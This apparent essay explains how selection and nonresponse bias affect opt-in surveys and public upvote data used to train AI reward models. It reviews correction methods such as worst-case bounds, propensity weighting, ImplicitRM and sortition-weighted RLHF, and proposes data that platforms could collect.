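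A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023), Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited by random sampling, with 29,937 adults in total. The opt-in samples had quotas for age by gender, race and education. Pew applied the same weighting to all six samples, but this did not make the opt-in samples as accurate as the panels. Two of the opt-in samples missed the known figures by 6.4 and 6.1 points on average.

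*Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual adjustment methods also assume honest and accurate answers, although commercial opt-in surveys contain considerable measurement error.

The Xbox correction had several advantages. Respondents supplied the traits that best predicted their votes, an outside source provided the population shares, and the sample included at least some members of even thinly represented groups, or people similar to them. Most importantly, people with the same recorded traits seem to have voted much alike whether or not they took the poll. Researchers could not have learned this from the Xbox data alone and could confirm it only after the election.

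Researchers can also correct a survey by using a known answer to estimate its bias. Chooi's adjustment reduced the error for Trump so much because it did this, using the data defect correlation from 2016. Since June 2021, the AP–NORC panel, another US survey, has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count, as Bradley and colleagues note. This makes the vaccination estimate correct by design, and researchers hope it also improves estimates for related questions.

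Yang and colleagues similarly used official vaccination rates to adjust the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine hesitancy, and its median error fell from 13 points to 1. But their correction used a model fitted to the Axios–Ipsos survey, and they measured the error against an estimate from that same model, so some of the agreement came from the shared model.

Both approaches depend on the bias carrying over from one election to the next or from one question to another. Chooi warns that the 2016 correlation may be less useful in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it selects people.

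## Detecting and correcting selection in vote data

When pollsters have corrected opt-in surveys successfully, they knew a good deal about both the respondents and the population. Researchers who use public vote data know much less. A dataset such as SHP gives the text of each reply, its community, the time its author posted it and a final score. It lacks most of what survey methods require:

| Missing from the data | What researchers can't do without it |
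|---|---|
| How many people saw each reply | Calculate a response rate or set limits on nonresponse bias |
| Who saw a reply and didn't vote | Estimate voting propensities or contact nonvoters |
| Voters' traits, such as age or experience | Poststratify, or test how sensitive a result is to selection |
| A code linking each person's votes | Count each person equally or pick a representative panel |
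| Separate totals of upvotes and downvotes | Calculate the share of positive votes |
| The time of each vote | Compare early and late voters |

Researchers can, however, use the community's name to correct for how many pairs each community contributed. In the earlier example, a dataset had 300 pairs from a forum for experienced cyclists and 100 from a beginners' forum, so short replies won 65 percent of all pairs. If half of the target population are beginners, giving the two forums equal weight lowers that figure to 50 percent. But the labels still come only from the people who voted in each forum.

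### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious way to deal with nonvoters is to assume nothing about them. Suppose a share $r$ of readers vote, a share $m$ of those voters favour reply A over reply B, and an unknown share $q$ of nonvoters do. Support for A among all readers is then

$$r\,m + (1-r)\,q$$

If 3 percent of readers vote and 80 percent of those voters favour A, then voters who favour A make up 2.4 percent of all readers. Anywhere from none to all of the 97 percent who didn't vote could also favour A, so its total support lies between 2.4 and 99.4 percent. The width of this range equals the share of readers who didn't vote, so a larger audience doesn't narrow it unless a larger share votes.

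In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) applied this reasoning to a New York Times/Siena College poll of the 2024 US presidential race. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses, a response rate of about 1.4 percent. Among respondents who chose Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4 percent chose Trump, and the usual margin of error was 2.5 points. When Dominitz and Manski allowed for every possible opinion among the nonrespondents, the estimate became 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

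Assumptions about nonrespondents can narrow the range a lot. If between 30 and 70 percent of them supported Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. Many pollsters would find it reasonable to assume that his support was 0 to 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. The estimate then becomes 49.5 percent with a margin of 5.1 points, and Trump's apparent lead disappears.

The same approach makes the vote example more informative. If nonvoters' support for A is within 10 points of the voters' 80 percent, support among all readers is between 70.3 and 89.7 percent. A would lose its majority only if fewer than about 49 percent of nonvoters favoured it, 31 points below the figure for voters. A researcher can then ask whether a gap that large is plausible.

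Dominitz and Manski also show that knowing respondents' age or education doesn't narrow the range if nothing is known about the nonrespondents' opinions. These traits help only when a researcher can justify tighter limits for particular groups. Weighting by them produces a single figure because it assumes that respondents and nonrespondents in each group think alike.

Even the widest range usually can't be calculated from public votes, because nobody outside the company knows how many people saw each reply. Where a site publishes view counts, they typically cover the whole page rather than each reply.

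### A robustness value for a label

A preference pair requires only a ranking, so a researcher can ask how unequal voting would have to be to reverse it. Under the propensity model, the ratio of the two replies' upvotes is

$$\frac{U_A}{U_B} = \frac{n_A}{n_B} \times \frac{a_A}{a_B} \times \frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where $U$ is the number of upvotes, $n$ the number of readers, $a$ the share who approve and $p$ the voting propensity of those who approve. With equal audiences, the first ratio on the right is 1. This gives the earlier rule for wide leads: chance aside, a 2 to 1 label is wrong only if A's approvers vote at more than twice the rate of B's, because the approval ratio would have to be below 1.

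The ratio of the two replies' upvotes can serve as a robustness value for the label. Unlike the worst-case bounds, it doesn't require knowing the audience size, only assuming that it was the same for both replies. A ratio of 1.1 offers little protection against selection bias, while a ratio of 10 offers a lot.

The lead needed to show which reply most readers prefer depends on how much their propensity to vote varies. In the forum where experienced cyclists voted 6 percent of the time and beginners 1 percent, readers who liked the short reply voted at about twice the rate of those who liked the long one, so a 2 to 1 lead for the short reply would barely have been enough. Any lead above 6 to 1 in that forum would reflect the majority's preference, because the two groups' voting rates could differ by at most a factor of 6, even if only experienced cyclists liked one reply and only beginners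 liked the other.

The guarantee is weaker when there are few votes. If votes arrive independently, a result of 200 upvotes to 100 downvotes is compatible with an underlying ratio as low as about 1.6, based on a 95 percent confidence interval. A result of 20 to 10 is compatible with no lead. A careful researcher would therefore use the lower limit of the interval as the robustness value, not the observed ratio.

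Unequal exposure also weakens the protection a vote lead gives. If A had one and a half times as many readers as B, a 2 to 1 lead for A would protect only against a propensity ratio of up to 1.33. The fivefold difference in attention that Lerman and Hogg found between list positions would leave no margin.

The biggest practical problem is that public scores are often net scores, meaning upvotes minus downvotes. Suppose 10,000 people read each of two replies, and 50 percent approve of A while 52 percent approve of B. If 2 percent of approving readers upvote, A gets 100 upvotes and B gets 104. If 1.6 percent of A's disapproving readers and 1.96 percent of B's downvote, A gets 80 downvotes and B gets 94. The net scores are then 20 for A and 10 for B. The less popular reply scores twice as high because of a difference of less than a quarter in how often disapproving readers downvote. The robustness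 value applies only to upvotes, so researchers can't calculate it from net scores.

Herding reduces the value in the same way as exposure. If a stray early vote raised A's total by 25 percent, as on the news site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, removing that effect would shrink a 2 to 1 lead to 1.6 to 1. Votes that influence each other also contain less information than independent ones, so the allowance for chance should be larger.

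### Asking nonvoters, and comparing early and late voters

A direct test of nonresponse bias is to ask some of the people who didn't respond. Survey organisations do this by selecting a random group of nonrespondents and trying harder to reach them, for example with a larger payment or another type of questionnaire.

Only the site itself can follow up its nonvoters. Suppose it contacts 400 of them, chosen at random, in the example with a 3 percent voting rate. If all of them answer and 45 percent favour A, support among all readers is about 46 percent, plus or minus 5 points, so the 80 percent among voters greatly overstated it. If only 200 answer, with the same split, the worst-case range runs from 24 to 73 percent, before allowing for chance. That range is still too wide to settle the ranking, but it is much narrower than the original 97 points.

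When a follow-up is impossible, survey researchers sometimes compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after several reminders. Late respondents may resemble nonrespondents because they almost didn't answer. If support for a proposal falls steadily from the first wave of answers to the last, it may be lower still among people who never answered.

This reasoning doesn't apply well to votes. Forum readers don't get reminders to vote, so a late voter isn't necessarily a reluctant one and may just have found the page later, perhaps through a search engine. Late voters also see a score that early voters helped create, and they may see the replies in a different order. If 90 percent of a reply's first 50 votes are positive and 70 percent of the next 50, the later voters may have different tastes, or they may be correcting a score they consider too high. Comparing early and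 late votes is more useful if the site hides scores and shuffles the replies, but the comparison still describes only people who voted.

### Sensitivity measures

Rebecca Andridge and Roderick Little developed a method that lies between assuming nothing about nonrespondents and assuming that they resemble respondents. Andridge tested it on the two large surveys that overestimated US vaccination in 2021 in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates* (2023).

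The method begins with a model that predicts respondents' answers from traits such as age and education. Each person's prediction, called a proxy, is how likely someone with those traits is to be vaccinated. The researcher compares the respondents' average proxy with the population's. If the respondents' average is higher, the survey's estimate of the vaccination rate is probably too high.

How far to lower it depends on a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which the researcher can't estimate from the data. At $\phi = 0$, responding depends on the traits but not on vaccination itself, so the answers are missing at random. At $\phi = 1$, it depends on vaccination and not separately on the proxy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and an underlying tendency to be vaccinated, the gap in the proxy is multiplied by

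$$\frac{\phi + (1-\phi)\rho}{\phi\rho + (1-\phi)}$$

This factor equals $\rho$ when $\phi$ is 0, 1 when $\phi$ is 0.5 and $1/\rho$ when $\phi$ is 1.

Suppose 60 percent of voters approve of a reply, and their average proxy is 0.2 standard deviations above that of all readers. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the underlying tendency to approve, the method lowers its estimate of that tendency by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. This gives approval rates of about 56, 52 and 44 percent if nonvoters' opinions are as spread out as voters' and voters are a tiny share of readers. With a correlation of 0.25, the estimates are 58, 52 and 29 percent. The range widens because a proxy that barely predicts opinion provides little evidence about nonvoters.

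Andridge used age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, and the resulting intervals included the official vaccination rate in every wave of both surveys, whereas the surveys' own intervals included it only twice. For the Facebook survey, the middle setting of 0.5 gave estimates close to the official rate throughout. For the Household Pulse, the same setting overcorrected at first, when the survey's error was still small, and became accurate in the last two waves.

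The method detected the right direction of bias each time, but it can only move an estimate in the direction that the traits suggest. If a survey had too many people from highly vaccinated groups, but unvaccinated people within each group were more likely to respond, the correction could go the wrong way. Demographics also predicted vaccination fairly well. They were generally weaker predictors of vaccine hesitancy, and the intervals for hesitancy were about 30 points wide in the Facebook survey and 40 in the Household Pulse.

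*Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) extends such measures from averages to relationships between variables. These relationships are closer to what a reward model learns, since the model estimates how approval depends on features of a reply. But the calculation still requires data on each sampled person's traits and summary statistics for the population, and a public file of votes contains neither.

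Even a platform that records some traits will miss others, such as attachment to the site. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, show how large the resulting error could be. If $w$ are the weights a researcher used, $Y$ is the opinion and the ideal weights would also account for the missing trait, the bias is

$$\rho_{\varepsilon,Y}\sqrt{\text{var}(Y)\,\text{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

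Here $R^2$ measures the variation in the errors in the weights relative to the variation in the ideal weights, and $\rho_{\varepsilon,Y}$ is the correlation between those errors and opinion. Both are unknown, so the researcher tries a range of values.

In the earlier example with 80 male and 20 female voters, weighting lowered approval from 56 to 50 percent. If $R^2$ is 0.2 and the correlation is 0.3, the weighted figure is still off by nearly 6 points, about as much as weighting changed it. Hartman and Huang stress that no test can confirm that weights include everything important. In one of their examples, a Michigan poll before the 2020 US presidential election, weighting reduced Joe Biden's lead from 7.3 points to 4.6, but he won the state by 2.8.

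### Weighting votes by propensity

Inverse propensity weighting divides each vote by the probability that the person would vote. If someone had a 1 percent chance of voting, their vote counts as 100, to represent them and 99 similar readers who didn't vote.

In the seized pedal example, the 2,000 experienced readers voted 6 percent of the time and the 8,000 beginners 1 percent. Each experienced cyclist's vote therefore counts as 16.7 and each beginner's as 100:

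| Group | Upvotes | Downvotes | Weighted upvotes | Weighted downvotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 96 | 24 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Beginners | 24 | 56 | 2,400 | 5,600 |

The weighted upvotes come to 4,000 out of 10,000, which gives the true approval rate of 40 percent. Poststratification gave the same answer using each group's share of readers instead of its chance of voting.

The estimate is accurate only if the propensities are. If a researcher believes that beginners vote 2 percent of the time, each of their votes counts as 50 and the estimate is 47 percent. The method is also unstable when propensities are very low, because a few votes with huge weights can determine the result. It can't represent people who have no chance of voting, because they cast no votes to weight. The Facebook vaccination survey combined this method with poststratification, and its estimate was still 17 points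 too high.

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which predicts each reader's opinion whether or not the person voted. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for reader $i$, $y_i$ the actual opinion, $p_i$ the voting propensity and $R_i$ is 1 for voters and 0 for others, the estimate is the average over all readers of

$$\hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{p_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

The first part predicts an opinion for everyone. The second measures the prediction error among people who voted and applies it, with inverse weights, to everyone else.

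Suppose the model correctly predicts that 80 percent of experienced cyclists approve, but predicts 50 percent for beginners when the true figure is 30. The predictions average 56 percent across all readers. Approval among beginners who voted was 20 points lower than predicted, and these voters represent 80 percent of readers, so the correction subtracts 16 points and the estimate is 40 percent. If the predictions had been right and the propensities wrong, the errors among voters would have averaged zero and the estimate would still have been 40 percent.

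The name reflects the fact that either model can be wrong as long as the other is right. If both are wrong, this protection is lost. For example, combining the predictions above with a 2 percent propensity for beginners gives 48 percent, slightly worse than weighting alone.

In *CausalRM* (2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues applied propensity weighting to reward models that learn from clicks, copies and upvotes. Their method allows for mistaken feedback and reweights examples according to the chance that a user would react. They report that a chatbot trained with the reward model improved by 49.2 percent on one safety benchmark and 32.7 percent on another. Such benchmarks can show that the chatbot behaves better, but they don't test whether the reward model has recovered the opinions of users who gave no feedback.

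### ImplicitRM and its test on simulated users

Upvotes and similar reactions pose another problem because they never record disapproval. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM, their method based on preference times action, for such data and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It divides cases into four groups by whether the user approves and whether the user acts.

One part of the model estimates the probability $y$ that a user approves of a response, and another estimates the probability $t$ that the user acts. For a response without a reaction, the probability that the user approved is

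$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

If $y$ is 0.6 and $t$ is 0.9, this equals 0.13, so silence is strong evidence of disapproval. If $t$ is 0.02, it equals 0.595, so silence provides almost no information. The method uses these probabilities as provisional labels, updates both estimates, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true ratings and 0 for predictions no better than the average rating:

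| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, plain inverse weighting and doubly robust estimation both did worse than no correction. Doubly robust estimation also did worse than no correction on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmfulness ratings. The researchers explain that these methods require both positive and negative answers, so using them here meant treating every missing answer as negative. The weights corrected for selection but left many false negatives in the data. More elaborate versions of both methods did beat the uncorrected model.

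The table may understate how well inverse weighting performs on two datasets. The reported prediction errors imply an R² of about 0.20 on UltraFeedback and 0.70 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The HelpSteer scores are consistent with the reported errors, so inverse weighting still fails on that dataset.

The researchers simulated the user reactions in this experiment by splitting existing ratings at the median into approval and disapproval. For UltraFeedback, even the ratings came from the AI model GPT-4.

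The simulated selection was also simpler than the kind that motivates the method. According to the paper's appendix, a simulated user's chance of acting depended on the true label, and the researchers then hid or restored positive signals at random to reach the desired number, so every approved response seems to have had the same chance of getting a reaction. On a forum, readers who like short replies may vote more often than readers who like long ones, but the simulation did not include differences of this kind.

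The high score on PKU-SafeRLHF may also be partly due to the language model used to represent the text, *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*. According to its Hugging Face card, this is a reward model whose licence derives from a version of PKU-SafeRLHF, so it may already have learned from similar labels. That doesn't explain the improvement over the uncorrected method, which used the same model. ImplicitRM also improved results with general language models, raising R² from 0.48 to 0.75 with Qwen3-8B.

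### Two explanations for the same vote rate

The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased is sound, but it assumes correct probabilities of belonging to the four groups. Estimating those probabilities correctly is most of the problem.

If 80 percent of users approve of a response and 10 percent of those who approve react to it, 8 percent of all users react. The rate is the same if 10 percent approve and 80 percent of those react. The probability that a silent user approved is 0.78 under a model that uses the first explanation and 0.02 under one that uses the second. The same records therefore lead to nearly opposite training labels, and more records of the same kind wouldn't show which set is right.

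ImplicitRM's two estimators, one for approval and one for action, have symmetric objectives. Swapping the two estimates leaves the predicted reactions unchanged, so the fit to the data can't show which one should be treated as the reward.

Statisticians know this as a problem of learning from positive and unlabelled data. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) state that the two probabilities can't be separated in general. They prove that if both follow logistic curves, the two curves can be recovered, but not which curve belongs to which probability, as in the 0.8 and 0.1 example. To decide which is which, they assume that one has larger coefficients, but nothing about voting suggests which one that should be.

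Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the problem "ill-defined" when the propensities are unknown. They point out that a model can fit the data perfectly by assuming that everyone who approves reacts, which amounts to making no correction. They then discuss extra assumptions that would help. One is that propensity depends on only a few known features. Another is that, for each combination of those features, some cases are certain to be positive, as a web page with a "buy" button is certain to be commercial.

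Propensity, the chance that a reader who approves of a reply upvotes it, could be estimated from replies that every reader approves of. Suppose propensity depends only on length, and the best short reply gets upvotes from 4 percent of its readers while the best long one gets them from 2 percent. If every reader approves of both, those figures are the propensities. A short reply with a 2 percent upvote rate then has 50 percent approval and a long one with a 1.5 percent rate has 75 percent, so the long reply should rank higher despite its lower upvote rate. But if only half the readers approve of the best long reply, the propensity for long replies is 4 percent. Approval for the long reply with the 1.5 percent rate then falls to 37.5 percent, and the short reply should rank higher.

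Knowing the overall voting rate doesn't resolve this either. In the cycling forum, 2 percent of the short reply's readers voted and 1.2 percent upvoted it. Dividing the upvote rate by the voting rate gives 60 percent approval instead of the true 40, because readers who liked the reply were more likely to vote. Correcting the estimate requires knowing how often approving readers vote, which in turn requires knowing who approves.

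A small random sample can provide information that thousands of extra reactions can't. If 100 randomly chosen users all give their opinion of the response above, the result should be near 80 or near 10 percent, and sampling error is very unlikely to make one look like the other. Bekker and Davis mention a similar solution for simpler cases, in which researchers label a few randomly chosen examples to learn how common positives are.

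### Reweighting known raters

Selection bias is easier to correct when researchers know who gave each judgment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses sortition, the random selection of citizens for a public body, to make a group of raters resemble American adults.

Researchers started with 1,394 people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, allowing each category to differ from its target by up to a tenth. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 members. They then used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies to set up a lottery over the possible panels. The algorithm maximized the lowest chance any person had of being selected, then the next lowest, and so on.

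The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its 5,737 preference pairs. For the "soft panel", they kept all 57,750 pairs but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn. Apart from these weights, both approaches counted each person equally, regardless of how many comparisons they had supplied.

The comparison of the trained models used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times. Among 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on the soft panel beat the one trained on everyone without weights in 52.0 percent of comparisons, and the one trained on the hard panel beat it in 61.8 percent. The hard-panel model also won 57.6 percent of comparisons with a model trained on PRISM's own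 US sample of 230 people.

The hard panel did much better than the soft panel, which is puzzling because the researchers prove that the soft panel's objective equals the hard panel's averaged over all possible draws. Better representation on average therefore can't explain the difference. The particular 145 people drawn may have helped, or the model may have benefited from seeing a small set of pairs many times. Training the hard-panel model for fewer steps, so that it changed about as much as the others, reduced the gaps only slightly. A model trained on 145 people chosen without quotas would help show how much the quotas matter.

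The soft panel's result is better evidence about weighting because the panel used the same pairs as the baseline. The result was only 2 points above an even split, and some of that margin may come from counting people equally, which the baseline did not do.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. Using them to represent Americans assumes that people with the same seven traits have similar preferences in both countries. An AI model made the final judgments, so the study doesn't show whether Americans would prefer the resulting answers.

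None of this is possible with anonymous votes. A researcher can't check a quota without knowing voters' traits, and can't count people equally without a code for each voter, because a thousand votes could have come from a thousand people or from fifty. Sana and colleagues note that PRISM is unusual in recording raters' backgrounds.

### What a platform could collect

Websites could fill most of these gaps with modest effort, since they already control what readers see and where votes are recorded. The simplest addition is a record of impressions, meaning which replies appeared on a reader's screen, in what position and with what visible score. Recording a random sample of visits would be enough for researchers to estimate each reply's voting rate, calculate worst-case bounds and adjust for exposure. An impression doesn't prove that anyone read the reply, but it is much better evidence than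 a page view.

Voter traits are more sensitive. A platform could ask a sample of readers a few questions, including some relevant to the subject, such as whether they have ever removed a pedal. It could keep individual answers private, calculate corrected scores itself and publish only the results, leaving out groups so small that someone might identify their members. It should ask nonvoters the same questions, because data on voters alone can't show how they differ from the rest of the audience.

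Platforms could also ask randomly chosen readers to vote. Suppose that 2 percent of readers normally vote on a reply, and 80 percent of their votes are positive. Among readers who are asked, 20 percent vote, and 60 percent of those votes are positive. For every 10,000 readers, the request adds 1,800 votes, of which 1,040 are positive. If the request doesn't change how the usual voters vote, about 58 percent of the added voters approve. The worst-case range for the share of all readers who approve also narrows, from 1.6 to 99.6 percent down to 12 to 92 percent. Hiding the score and shuffling the replies for these readers would remove most of the herding and position effects.

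Unlike Stack Overflow's free votes, such requests could also reach anonymous visitors.

None of these steps reaches people who never visit the site. To learn the preferences of a wider population, a developer would need to ask a small probability sample, in which everyone in that population has a known chance of selection, to judge some of the same pairs. Bradley and colleagues found with the vaccination surveys that a small sample of this kind can be far more accurate than a huge survey that leaves many people out.

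For example, 500 people could each judge 20 pairs, giving ten judgments on each of 1,000 pairs. Ten judgments are too few to determine which reply people prefer in any one pair, but the judgments across all pairs can show patterns in the voters' errors. If short replies win 65 percent of otherwise similar pairs in the votes but only 50 percent in the sample judgments, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that a reward model trained on the votes scores short replies about 0.62 too high. The developer could subtract that amount and check the correction on a separate set of pairs.

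Some people selected for the sample won't respond, but the researchers will know how many and can follow up with them. They should also offer "no preference" as an answer, because many people outside the forum may never have thought about seized pedals. Whom to sample depends on whom the label is meant to represent. For a general chatbot, the obvious choice is its users, and the company that runs it can sample them at random.
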